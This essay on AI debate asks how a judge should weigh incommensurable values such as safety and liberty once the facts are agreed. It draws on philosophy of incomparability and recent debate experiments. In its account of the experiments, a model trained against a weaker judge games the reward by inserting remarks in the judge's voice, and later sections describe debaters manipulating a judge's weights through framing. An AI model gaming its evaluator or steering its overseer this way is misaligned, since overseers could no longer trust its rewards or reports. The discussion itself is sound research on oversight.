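# Weighing incommensurable values after the facts of an AI debate are settled

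## What settled facts leave the judge to decide

AI debate is a procedure for supervising AI systems on questions that a person could not reliably answer alone. Two AI debaters argue for competing answers, and a judge, who is either a person or a model standing in for one, decides who wins. Most work on debate concerns questions with a right answer, such as whether a proof holds or a program runs correctly. But people also ask AI systems about policy and ethics. On those questions, a judge can accept every factual statement from both sides and still have no answer, because the options serve different values, such as safety and freedom.

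Philosophers call two values incommensurable when they have no common unit of measurement. To choose between options that involve such values, the judge needs weights, meaning how much a given gain in one value counts against a given gain in another. These weights do not obviously follow from the facts, so someone has to set them.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following a plain instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The debaters receive a zero-sum reward, so each learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

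These rules do not reward honesty directly. The proposal relies on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If Alice says something false, Bob can win by pointing it out. If Alice defends it, Bob can attack the defence, and so on until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and not others. Where it holds, they hope training will settle at a point where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because neither could do better by switching strategy.

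Counting prime numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some very large number. The judge cannot recount them, so Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the faulty half until they disagree about a single number. The judge needs only a few additions and one primality check. The mathematical version of the argument replaces the judge with a fast algorithm, which it takes as given. Optimal debaters can then get correct verdicts from that algorithm on problems as hard as perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go.

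A judge's values can affect more than the debates that judge decides. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most debates. After training, the system can also give its opening answer without a debate. A judge who cares a great deal about liberty could therefore influence the answers of a system whose users never see a debate or learn how much weight liberty got.

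### Alaska or Bali

The best-known example in the 2018 paper is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then says that Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins.

The debaters leave out a lot, including Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers, and the fact that it is February. Irving and colleagues intend these omissions. The possible arguments and replies form a tree far too large to show anyone, and a debate follows one path through it. If both debaters are strong, the path is evidence about the whole tree, since Alice would have taken a better branch if she had one.

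The passport branch is factual from start to finish, and a look at the passport office's processing times would close it. Closing it does not choose the holiday, though. Someone who knows everything about both places, and who likes warm beaches and also likes empty mountains, still has to pick. The 2018 argument for two-round debates starts from a judge who can already rank any pair of destinations. Later in the paper Irving and colleagues do consider a judge who can't. Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare with confidence, and Bob would then have to produce an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets in this way. (Whether such options really are incomparable, or are "on a par" in some sense that still allows comparison, is a separate philosophical dispute.)

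A later essay, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which calls for experiments on how well people judge debates, retells the story with a fuller tree of arguments. In one branch, a debater objects that Bali is too hot, and the other replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. The judge can confirm that reply because it is a fact about the judge's own preferences. But elsewhere in the tree, a debater dismisses a drawback as insignificant compared with the length of the trip, or says that there are no larger considerations. Accepting these claims requires the judge to do some weighing, even though they look like statements of fact.

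This is harmless when the judge is choosing their own holiday, but less comfortable when the judge decides for other people, who may weigh things differently. According to the essay, individuals and cultures will probably still disagree about which actions are good or bad even at "reflective equilibrium", the state in which people have unlimited knowledge and time to think and have shed their biases.

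### Cameras in a city

To illustrate the leftover step, suppose a city is deciding what to do about face-recognition cameras. Option A installs them everywhere, option B installs none, and option C lets the police use them only with a court order. Each option has a score from 0 to 100 for safety and another for liberty. Both debaters and the judge accept all six scores, though such agreement would be hard to get in a real city.

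The two columns of scores share no unit. Ten points of safety and ten points of liberty have only the word "points" in common. To get a single total the judge needs a rule, and the simplest one is additive. Let w be the weight on safety, between 0 and 1, and let liberty get the rest:

total = w × safety + (1 − w) × liberty

| Option | Safety | Liberty | Total at w = 0.45 | Total at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
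| A: cameras everywhere | 80 | 20 | 47 | 56 |
| B: no cameras | 30 | 90 | 63 | 54 |
| C: court order only | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A judge who gives safety a weight of 0.45 chooses B, and one who gives it 0.6 chooses C. If A and B were the only options, the first judge would award the debate to B by 16 points and the second would award it to A by 2. Neither judge is mistaken about cameras, crime or courts, and no further fact of that kind would make them agree, because they already share all of those facts.

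This difference between the judges affects the reward. Training reinforces the debater that defends B if the first judge decides, and the one that defends C if the second does, even though both debaters may have been honest.

### Why the last step does not break into parts

Irving and colleagues recognized part of the difficulty, which is that many judgments require combining several lines of evidence, while a debate explores only one. They propose that one debater summarize all the considerations and the other challenge any part of the summary, so that the debate narrows to a single consideration. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but that it is unclear whether it gives the right outcome in general.

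The zooming-in procedure can handle the camera rule's addition, so the caveat seems not to apply, but the procedure takes for granted the weight that the parties disagree about. Suppose Alice defends C before the second judge by arguing that B totals only 54, because 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 90 = 18 + 36 = 54. Bob can defend B by attacking the 30, the 90, the arithmetic or the 0.6. An attack on the 30 leads to crime statistics and eventually to a record the judge can look up. The 90 works the same way, and anyone can check the arithmetic. All three are already settled in this example. The 0.6 can't be split into smaller ranges, and there is no single case the judge could test to settle it.

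A formal model by Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, helps to show what is missing. Their debaters reveal features of the world one at a time to a judge with limited patience. In the well-behaved case the features are independent pieces of evidence on a yes-or-no question. The judge's belief, written as log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no), starts at a prior value p₀, and each piece of evidence shifts it by a fixed amount:

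belief after n arguments = p₀ + ev₁ + ev₂ + … + evₙ

Strong debaters then have one best answer to give, and it makes no difference who speaks first. Kovařík and Carey offer this as a model of weighing pros and cons, such as when choosing a car. But each ev has a definite size, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no, and their judge knows the probabilities in advance. So in a factual debate, the weight of a consideration is also a fact. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct weight for safety against liberty. Even if there is, the judge in the camera case has no agreed probabilities from which to compute it.

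Their model also includes the bad case hinted at in the 2018 caveat. If the answer to a question depends on whether an odd or an even number of features are present, a judge who has seen all but one of the features still has only a 50% chance of answering correctly, and debate can fail completely. Values may interact too, if less drastically. Someone might hold that safety is worth little to people who are not free, and so multiply the two scores instead of adding them as the rule above does. That gives A 1,600, B 2,700 and C 3,600, and C wins without anyone specifying a weight. So the judge has to accept the additive rule itself before the totals mean anything.

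*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims, and a rule combines their answers into an answer to the whole claim. The paper assumes that the rule is simple and that all parties agree on it at the start. In its running example the rule is a majority vote, so a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. If Alice reports that two thirds do when there is in fact no majority, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking a random paper from those she counts as support. If she instead reports 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob can win just by showing that her case is too sensitive to small mistakes.

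In the camera debate, the combining rule is the weighted sum, which includes the weight w. Alice and Bob cannot agree on the rule at the start because they disagree about w. They could try turning the weight into a sub-claim, such as "safety deserves a weight of at least 0.5", and splitting that further. But in this model the splitting must eventually end with a human judge, who evaluates the last sub-claim directly. Li and colleagues treat that judgment as a black box, as they say all earlier theoretical work on debate has done. So the protocol would end by asking the judge for the weight and using whatever answer the judge gave.

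The best option can also be sensitive to small changes in the weights. At w = 0.5, options B and C both total 60, so 0.5 is a threshold weight, where the best option changes. A case for C that works at 0.51 but fails at 0.49 is about as fragile as a majority of 50 papers out of 99, and few people could credibly claim to know their own weights to two decimal places.

### What the 2026 experiments tested

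Debate did fairly well on questions with checkable answers in experiments published in May 2026. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic puzzle and a second model criticise it, while a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues unopposed for one answer. Debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 percentage points on a standard accuracy measure (macro-F1) in three of five pairings of models, and had no effect in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues describe the transfer of these results to fuzzier questions as a hypothesis.

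Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (August 2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which uses an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. A model solved mathematics problems for a weaker judge, either alone or against a critic. Alone, it learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting remarks in the judge's voice. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is called reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the answer key for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% when the model worked alone. The critic needed a word limit, because the judge favored long answers and without a limit the critic won almost every debate by writing at length.

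The newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), collected 507 human judgments on pairs of statements about science and technology, one true and one false. Judges were chosen so that about half started with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still far from reliable for a two-way choice, and consultancy brought no improvement.

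All three experiments measured success against an answer key, and there isn't one for w. They are therefore evidence only about the part of a policy debate where everyone comes to accept the six scores, which the camera example takes as done. Kenton and colleagues warn that value judgments may behave differently, because without an objective truth as an anchor, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones. The 2018 paper similarly remarks that one can easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs in photographs and remain sceptical about complex moral questions. I think the word-limit result should add to the worry about any judge, because if length alone can win a mathematics debate, it could presumably also move someone from 0.45 to 0.6, and no answer key would show that anything had gone wrong.

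### Three views on who supplies the weights

On the first view, the judge alone sets the weights, and the debaters argue only about the facts. On the second, the debaters may argue about the weights as they would about anything else, and the judge adopts whichever weighting has the better case. On the third, the judge still chooses the weights, but only after seeing which option would win under each weighting.

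## Why some options resist ranking

All three views assume that weights, once supplied, can settle the matter. Many philosophers doubt this. A judge might accept all six camera scores, think hard about safety and liberty, and still find that no particular weight seems right. The judge may have missed the correct weight, or there may not be one. If there is one, debating it is much like debating a question about prime numbers, only harder. Otherwise, one debater may win without being any closer to the truth than the other.

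### A missing unit is not a missing ranking

Options can lack a common unit and still be easy to rank. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, compares what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement contribute to a person's well-being. Nobody has a unit that measures both, but the achievement obviously contributes more. Similarly, a fourth camera proposal that scored 70 for both safety and liberty would beat the court-order option, which scores 60 for both, whatever a point of safety is worth in liberty.

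Writers in this field use the key terms in conflicting ways. Chang calls two options "incommensurable" when they lack a common unit of measurement. Joseph Raz, whose 1986 discussion most later writers start from, uses the word when neither option is better and they are not equally good. He also treats "incomparable" as a synonym, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes. For Chang, two things are incomparable only if no relation of value holds between them, and she argued in her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), that no valuable things are incomparable in that sense. Andersson and Herlitz, who edited a collection on the subject, use "incommensurability" for any case in which it is impossible to determine whether one option is better than, worse than or as good as the other. The safest term for two options is "not ranked" when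 neither is better and they are not equally good, because it leaves the explanation open.

### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Raz's best-known example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they may not be equally good either. If they were, adding a small raise to the legal career would make it the better option, and it seems odd that a small raise should settle the choice.

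Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. It has three premises:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The legal career with the raise is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the raise is not better than the musical career.

Suppose the two original careers are equally good. Equally good things can replace each other in any comparison, so the musical career can replace the plain legal career in premise 2. Law with the raise is then better than music, which contradicts premise 3. The careers are therefore not equally good, and since neither is better by premise 1, none of the three ordinary relations holds between them.

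Few people object to premise 2 or to swapping equals for equals. Critics attack premises 1 and 3, which rest only on how the choice looks to someone considering two very different lives.

Chang also insists that all three premises concern the same respect, which she calls the covering consideration. If premise 1 compares how fulfilling the careers are, but the raise only makes one of them more lucrative, the argument fails. A policy debate can go wrong in the same way. Cameras everywhere (option A) are better than no cameras (option B) for safety but worse for liberty. So before asking whether A and B are ranked, the judge needs to know whether the question is about what is good for the residents, what is just, or something else.

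### A range of weights

A simple model shows that the three premises are consistent. Suppose the judge in the camera debate finds every weight for safety from 0.45 to 0.6 acceptable. One option is better than another only if it has the higher total at every weight in that range. Two options are equally good if their totals match at every weight. Otherwise, they are not ranked.

Each total changes in a straight line as the weight goes up, so we only need to check the two ends of the range. The court-order option C totals 60 to B's 63 at a weight of 0.45, but 60 to B's 54 at 0.6. Suppose the city improves C slightly, perhaps by adding an independent review of each court order, and the new version, C+, scores 62 for both values.

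| Comparison | Lead at w = 0.45 | Lead at w = 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | −3 | +6 | not ranked |
| C+ over C | +2 | +2 | C+ is better |
| C+ over B | −1 | +8 | not ranked |
| C over A | +13 | +4 | C is better |
| A over B | −16 | +2 | not ranked |

The top three rows match the three premises of the small-improvement argument, and they are all true together. In this model, it still holds that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Being unranked does not carry over in this way, because C+ and B are unranked, and so are B and C, but C+ is better than C.

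A larger improvement, to 64 points on both values, would make the court-order option beat B at every weight, because B never totals more than 63. Option A loses to C at every weight, so the judge can reject A without choosing a weight.

When the range contains more than one weight, options with different scores are never equally good, because two options whose totals match at two different weights must have the same safety score and the same liberty score. If the range shrinks to 0.5 alone, B and C are equally good and C+ is better than both. If the range widens to include every weight from 0 to 1, one option is better than another only when it scores higher on both values.

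None of this arithmetic explains why the judge has a range in the first place. There are four main accounts.

### Ignorance

The range might only reflect what the judge doesn't know. Perhaps the correct weight is 0.53, so that C is better than B by 1.8 points, and the judge can't tell 0.53 from 0.48. In that case, the rule that an option must win at every weight to count as better describes what the judge can be sure of, but is wrong about which option is better.

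Donald Regan defended this kind of view in 1997, arguing from the requirements of practical reason that there is always a ranking. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reach the same conclusion by looking at how people use comparative words. They think vagueness, rather than ignorance, makes hard cases look unranked, but their arguments help anyone who believes that a ranking always exists. The inference "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's" sounds valid, but if the two papers could be unranked, its premise could be true and its conclusion false. It sounds equally valid with "beautiful", "interesting" or almost any other adjective.

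Their other main argument uses a long row of clarinet careers, each paying ten dollars more than the last. If the small-improvement argument works for one pair of neighbouring careers, it should work for every pair, so each pair has some legal career that is not ranked against either of them. Somewhere along the row, the careers go from not good to good, and the pair on either side of that line has its own unranked legal career. If that legal career is good, it is better than the lower-paid clarinet career, which is not good. If it is not good, the higher-paid clarinet career is better than it. In both cases the legal career is ranked against one of the pair, which contradicts the claim that it is ranked against neither.

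This argument relies on the principle that a good thing is always better than a thing that is not good, which Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl call Strong Monotonicity. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) disputes the arguments that start from it. The range model suggests how the principle might fail. Suppose an option counts as good if it totals at least 58 at every acceptable weight. C is good because it totals 60, and B is not because it totals only 54 at a weight of 0.6, but C is still not better than B. It is hard to say whether this is a reason to give up the principle or the model, since "C is good, B isn't, but C is no better" sounds very strange. Dorr and colleagues concede in a companion paper that some readers may take the controversial consequences of their view as further reasons to reject it.

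The main objection to the ignorance account comes from choices on which the chooser is the authority. Chang imagines someone tasting lemon sorbet and apple pie to decide which tastes better to them right now, and finding that neither does. A dollop of whipped cream improves the pie, but still neither tastes better. Anyone who suspects that the improvement was too small to notice can add more cream and some cinnamon until the pie is definitely better than it was. Apart from a small margin of error, the taster's own judgment makes it true that something tastes better to them, so it is hard to see what they could be ignorant of.

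A judge has no such authority over what is good for a city. Chang extends her argument from desserts to weightier choices by saying that people can be certain enough for practical purposes without strictly knowing, as when someone is sure enough that they switched off the kitchen light that they don't go back to check. She grants that higher stakes call for more confidence. Her example shows that a choice can be hard for reasons other than ignorance, but it doesn't show how often ignorance is the reason in politics, where there is a great deal people don't know.

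### Vagueness

Some men are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and some are borderline even after we count their hairs. "Better" may have borderline cases too. On this account, each weight from 0.45 to 0.6 is one permissible way of making "better" precise. At each of those weights, C is better than B, worse than B, or equally good, so one of the three must be true, but it isn't settled which. Requiring an option to win at every weight then defines "definitely better" and leaves "better" itself vague.

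This account assumes little that is new, because everyone already accepts that words are vague. Dorr and colleagues also use it to explain why the small-improvement argument is so persuasive. When people say that a borderline bald man is not bald but not *not* bald either, they don't mean to contradict themselves, only that he is not definitely one or the other. Similarly, someone who says that neither of two comedians is funnier and that they aren't equally funny may mean that neither is definitely funnier and that they aren't definitely equal. Dorr and colleagues point out that philosophers who argue for unranked options tend to hedge here, writing that we "might claim" that neither is better or that the answer is "perhaps not clear".

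In 1997 John Broome made the bolder argument that vagueness leaves no room for unranked options. Suppose the city improves option C in tiny steps until it clearly beats B, passing through a zone in which neither is better. The upper edge of that zone is surely blurred. For a version of C on that edge, it is false that B is better than C, but it is unclear, and so not false, that C is better than B. Broome then applies his collapsing principle, under which X is better than Y if it is false that Y is better than X and not false that X is better than Y. It follows that this version of C is better than B, so the edge isn't blurred there. The same reasoning removes every other blurred case, so the zone must either have perfectly sharp edges or not exist. Since sharp edges are implausible, Broome concludes that there is no such zone, only vagueness about which option is better.

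The collapsing principle is the weak point in Broome's argument. Dorr and colleagues share his conclusion but reject the principle because of a counterexample about a bronze statue. A sculptor is halfway through soldering a new bronze crown onto the statue, so it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the principle, the statue is heavier. But the statue is also not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it is not false that the two together are heavier than the statue. By the principle again, they are heavier. The statue's weight therefore falls strictly in between, as if it included only some of the crown, which is plainly wrong. Other philosophers have produced more counterexamples, and others have tried to repair the principle.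 The counterexamples do not show that unranked options exist, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they weaken Broome's case against them.

Chang has another objection to the view that hard choices are cases of vagueness. If it is unclear whether a man is bald, people may settle the matter either way. If hard choices were like that, it would always be rational to settle them arbitrarily, and they wouldn't be hard. She has also argued that people who settle a borderline case of baldness differently are not really disagreeing, whereas people who make a hard choice differently are. Dorr and colleagues reply that "good career" is as vague as any expression, yet people can't arbitrarily decide which careers are good. Their reply seems right, since jurors argue in earnest about whether a doubt is reasonable even though "reasonable" is a very vague term.

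### Incomparability

Raz takes the small-improvement argument at face value. Neither career is better, they aren't equally good, and there is no further fact about how they compare. On this account, there is no correct ranking of B and C behind the range of weights, because the two stand in no relation of value at all.

The best case for incomparability is that if C is better than B, some way of weighing safety against liberty must make it so, and there seems to be no reason to favour one way over similar ones. Dorr and colleagues collect several versions of this argument before rejecting it. Derek Parfit considers two painful ordeals, one longer and the other more intense, and denies that there is any scale for weighing length against intensity. Amartya Sen writes that inequality has many aspects, which give a clear ranking when they agree but may leave gaps in it when they conflict. John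 Maynard Keynes finds the same problem with probability, which would mean that it arises even in science. When one generalisation rests on more experiments and another on more varied ones, he thinks there may be no answer to which is more probable.

The range model fits Sen's version of this account, in which "better" is an incomplete ordering, but not Fred D'Agostino's stricter one. D'Agostino holds that in hard cases there is no rate at which people could trade one thing for the other. A range from 0.45 to 0.6 sets limits on such a rate, because it makes a point of safety worth between about 0.8 and 1.5 points of liberty. In the model, a big enough improvement always restores a ranking, which D'Agostino has no reason to expect.

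Chang objects that incomparability makes sensible choice impossible. Raz gives the example of someone who wants a pear more than a banana, though the two are incomparable. He says that this desire plays no part in the comparison but makes it rational to take the pear. Chang replies that if the desire is relevant, it should have counted from the start, and then the pear is better. If it isn't relevant, bringing it in later changes the question. When options are incomparable, she thinks, a person can only plump for one, and that choice is outside the scope of reason. But people choose rationally when they decide on careers, homes and whether to have children.

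She also mentions a simpler reading of Raz, in which a choice is rational if there is a reason for it and no overall reason against it. That reading is harder to dismiss. A judge who picks B because it protects liberty has a good reason, even if nothing makes B better than C.

### Parity

Chang proposes that two things can compare in a fourth way, besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". She calls this being "on a par".

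Chang's chaining argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. The argument then considers a row of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone who is a sculptor in name only, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so the two are comparable. Neighbors in the row are separated by a small difference of a single kind, and Chang thinks that such a difference can't turn two comparable things into incomparable ones. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the row, including Michelangelo. Since he is neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor equally creative, there must be a fourth way for the two to compare.

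Every step of the argument depends on the covering consideration, which must be "creativity" or something else that applies to both composers and sculptors. Without it, Mozart can't be said to beat the bad sculptor, and the series of comparisons can't begin. If the consideration doesn't apply to the options, as when someone asks whether the number four is tastier than fried eggs, there is no comparison that could fail.

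It is less clear that small steps are harmless. In the camera model, a court-order option that scored 53 for both values would lose to B at every weight, since B never totals less than 54. If its safety score were 56, it would total 54.8 at the upper end of the range and no longer lose at every weight. A three-point change in one value would therefore turn a ranked pair into an unranked one. Someone who believes in incomparability can say that this is where comparability stops. The argument also resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, which implies that a single grain is a heap. Several philosophers have published objections to the argument.

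Chang's later account of parity does not depend on the chain. In *Hard Choices* she describes a difference in value as having a size and, sometimes, a direction. When one thing is better, the difference is above zero and favours that thing, and when two things are equally good, the difference is zero. Sorbet and pie differ in how they please, so the difference is not zero, but it favours neither. She thinks this seems puzzling only to people who assume that values are structured like weights or lengths, where one amount must be more than, less than or equal to another.

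The model can represent this loosely. C's lead over B runs from −3 to +6, so it isn't always zero, but it has no consistent direction. Wlodek Rabinowicz has developed a related idea using preferences. On his definitions, X is better than Y if everyone is rationally required to prefer X, and the two are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. Each weight in the range would then stand for one permissible set of preferences. Chang is sympathetic to this approach but doesn't want to define value by the attitudes people should have. She also thinks that models that assume units where there are none are inaccurate at best. This criticism would apply to the camera model, which still assumes a precise score for every option at every weight.

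Dorr and colleagues find a technical flaw in Rabinowicz's definitions, and the camera rule shares it. Suppose the range runs from 0.5 to 0.6, and C ties with B at 0.5 but beats it at every other weight. Then C is at least as good as B at every weight, and B is not at least as good as C, but the rule still doesn't count C as better. An easy repair is to count one option as better than another if it wins at some weight and loses at none.

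The usual objection to parity is that we don't need a fourth relation if vagueness can explain the hard cases. Erik Carlson has also argued that parity can be defined from the three familiar relations, in which case it would not be a fourth basic relation.

### What people say when asked

Philosophers have mostly tested these premises against their own judgments, but Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested them on workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

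In one study, 99 people considered a hard choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as an artist. Another 97 considered an easy one, between two successful law firms. Participants could answer that one option was better than the other, worse, or neither. The researchers then added two extra holidays to one option and asked again. In the hard case, 42 people first answered "neither", and 33 of them gave the same answer again. In the easy case, about 92 people first answered "neither", but only 9 of them repeated that answer, and 78 switched to the firm with the extra holidays. A second study replaced the careers with going out with friends or doing sports, and the holidays with one dollar. In its hard case, 60% of those who had first answered "neither" did so again.

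So people do treat the two kinds of choice differently, but support for the whole argument was weaker. On the last question, 20 of the 33 (61%) agreed that a legal career with the extra holidays is better than one without. That share was not significantly above chance, and those 20 were about a fifth of the 99 people who saw the hard case. In the second study the share was 71%, which was significantly above chance.

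Messerli and Reuter's data are not strong enough to refute Regan, although they conclude that the data seem to do so. Participants had no way to answer "I can't tell", so anyone who was unsure probably chose "neither". Messerli and Reuter think it implausible that people who were merely unsure would remain so after the holidays were added, but they would if their uncertainty was greater than the value of two holidays. Messerli and Reuter also describe the 20 people as violating transitivity, the rule that rankings carry over from one pair to the next. In the range model, those people made no mistake, because only "better" has to carry over.

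In a third study, Messerli and Reuter tried to distinguish incomparability from looser kinds of comparability. Of 155 people, 71 judged careers in law and architecture to be neither better nor worse than each other, and then said how many extra holidays would make them prefer one. The average was about nine. Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, the holidays alone would decide the choice, so people who cared more about holidays should ask for fewer. They found almost no correlation (−0.07) and took this as evidence against incomparability. But the range model also predicts that these people should ask for fewer, because the improvement has to be worth a certain amount before it settles the choice, and they need fewer holidays to reach that amount. The missing correlation therefore counts about equally against both, unless people's ratings of how much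 they like holidays were too crude to reveal anything. Messerli and Reuter also note that they tested only one pair of careers.

A follow-up by Reuter and Messerli, *How Not to Characterize a Hard Choice*, reports experiments that challenge the claim that a failure of transitivity underlies hard choices. All of this evidence concerns people's preferences about their own lives, whereas a judge in a policy debate weighs things for others. The experiments make it credible that the puzzle is real for many ordinary people, but they don't show which account of it is correct.

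### Whether a debate over weights has a right answer

Suppose Alice defends the court-order option C, Bob defends B, and they disagree only about how much weight to give safety. If the difficulty is ignorance of the correct weight, their debate has a right answer. C is better if that weight is above 0.5, and B is better if it is below. Good arguments could be evidence about which side of 0.5 it falls on.

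If the difficulty is vagueness, neither debater is definitely right. Dorr and colleagues would add that either C is better, B is better, or they are still equal, but that it is indefinite which, and learning more would not change that. A verdict for Alice would then settle a borderline case by decision, much as a law does when it sets the age of adulthood at eighteen.

On Raz's account, neither B nor C is better, so a judge who rewards Alice for claiming that C is better, or Bob for claiming that B is, rewards a falsehood. Chang agrees that both claims are false, but she holds that the options are on a par, which is a positive claim about how they compare. She also believes that a person can choose rationally between such options.

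On every account, the debaters still have much to argue about, because they can contest the range of acceptable weights. Weights from 0.45 to 0.6 rule out option A, but A ties with C at exactly two thirds, and at 0.7 it totals 62 and beats C. A debater defending A would need to show only that 0.7 is an acceptable weight for safety, not that it is the right one. Even someone who denies that there is a right answer between B and C can think there is one about whether 0.7 is acceptable. But the limits of the range may also be vague or unknown, in which case the same dispute arises over weights near those limits.

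## The case for leaving the weights to the judge

The simplest way to handle a dispute over weights is to leave it to the judge. In the camera debate, Alice and Bob would argue about the six scores only until the judge accepted them. The judge alone would then decide how much liberty a point of safety is worth.

In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (2023), the philosopher Atay Kozlovski explains why someone might want to leave the weights to the judge. When a question has a right answer, he writes, people work like detectives, and an AI system may be the better detective. But when neither option is better and they aren't equally good, there is no right answer to find. People then work like authors, and decide what kind of person, company or society they want to be. Kozlovski thinks that whether to keep a choice away from AI depends on whether it has a right answer. He doesn't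 consider high stakes a reason to do so, since algorithms already trade shares and drive cars.

This view also requires changing the reward. If Alice is rewarded only when the judge picks her option, she has a reason to influence the weights even if the rules don't let her mention them. A consistent version would reward debaters for factual claims that survive challenge, whichever option the judge chooses.

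### Authority

One argument for this view is that the people who have to live with a choice should make it. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang compares AI systems that choose for people to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, spouse and city. Even if none of the choices is bad, the child loses something by not making them, and Chang thinks the loss would be worse if an AI system chose instead of the parents.

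The comparison works best when the judge is choosing for themselves. A judge in a training debate about a city's cameras probably doesn't live there, so the argument gives the judge no better claim to set the weights than the debaters have. It supports letting the residents, or people they elected, set the weights.

A judge can also hear arguments about the weights without giving up the authority to set them. A city council that hears from the police and from civil liberties groups keeps its authority, even though both groups want to change how much it cares about safety. The argument for leaving the weights to the judge is about who decides, and it doesn't determine what the judge may hear first.

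### No truth to track

If Alice argues for a weight of 0.6, Bob argues for 0.45, and neither says anything false, the advantage that debate is meant to give honesty doesn't help. The verdict would show only which debater was more persuasive.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, holds that there are no correct weights. He follows the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that basic values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, imagines ethics experts who agree about everything and have no doubts. They might still conclude that several weightings are permissible and none is uniquely correct, so the problem needn't come from ignorance or disagreement.

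Spizzirri is more confident in his claim than current philosophy justifies. Even if he is right, debaters could still argue about the limits of the acceptable range.

The lack of a right answer is a reason to expect little from a debate over weights, but it doesn't justify trusting the judge's weight more. If 0.6 isn't the correct weight when Alice argues for it, it isn't correct when the judge picks it unaided either. To favor the judge's weight, the argument also has to rely on the judge's authority.

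### Manipulation

A debater who is rewarded for winning will look for the easiest way to win. Suppose the judge starts with a weight of 0.45 on safety, which puts B (no cameras) ahead of C (cameras with a court order) by 63 to 60. To win on the facts, Alice would have to convince the judge that C deserves over three more points on both values, and Bob could point to the records. She could also win by leaving the scores alone and persuading the judge to raise the weight on safety to 0.51. The better debate gets at catching false statements, the more attractive it becomes to argue about the weight instead.

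Bob has the opposite incentive, but his arguments can cancel hers out only if both cases are equally easy to make, and they may not be. A story about one victim of a violent attack is probably easier to tell than a story about a million people who are each slightly less free.

This matters because of how judges' errors add up in training. In its plan for training AI by debate, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects random mistakes to average out but worries about systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on people's emotions. It suggests letting debaters block claims about which people tend to be systematically wrong. A ban on arguing about weights is a blunter version of the same idea. How much it would help depends on how easily arguments change people's weights, which experiments can measure.

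### Silence is not neutral

Even if debaters never mention weights, they can influence the judge's weights through the order and wording of the facts. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the researchers described the safer response as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but when they described it as letting 400 die, 22% did.

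The scoring scale can have a similar effect. Suppose Alice proposes to score safety from 0 for the least safe of the three options to 100 for the safest. Option A (cameras everywhere) rises from 80 to 100, B falls from 30 to 0, and C stays at 60. Nothing about cameras or crime has changed. But consider a judge who gives safety and liberty equal weight:

| Option | Total on the old scale | Total on the new scale |
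|---|---|---|
| A: cameras everywhere | 50 | 60 |
| B: no cameras | 60 | 45 |
| C: court order only | 60 | 60 |

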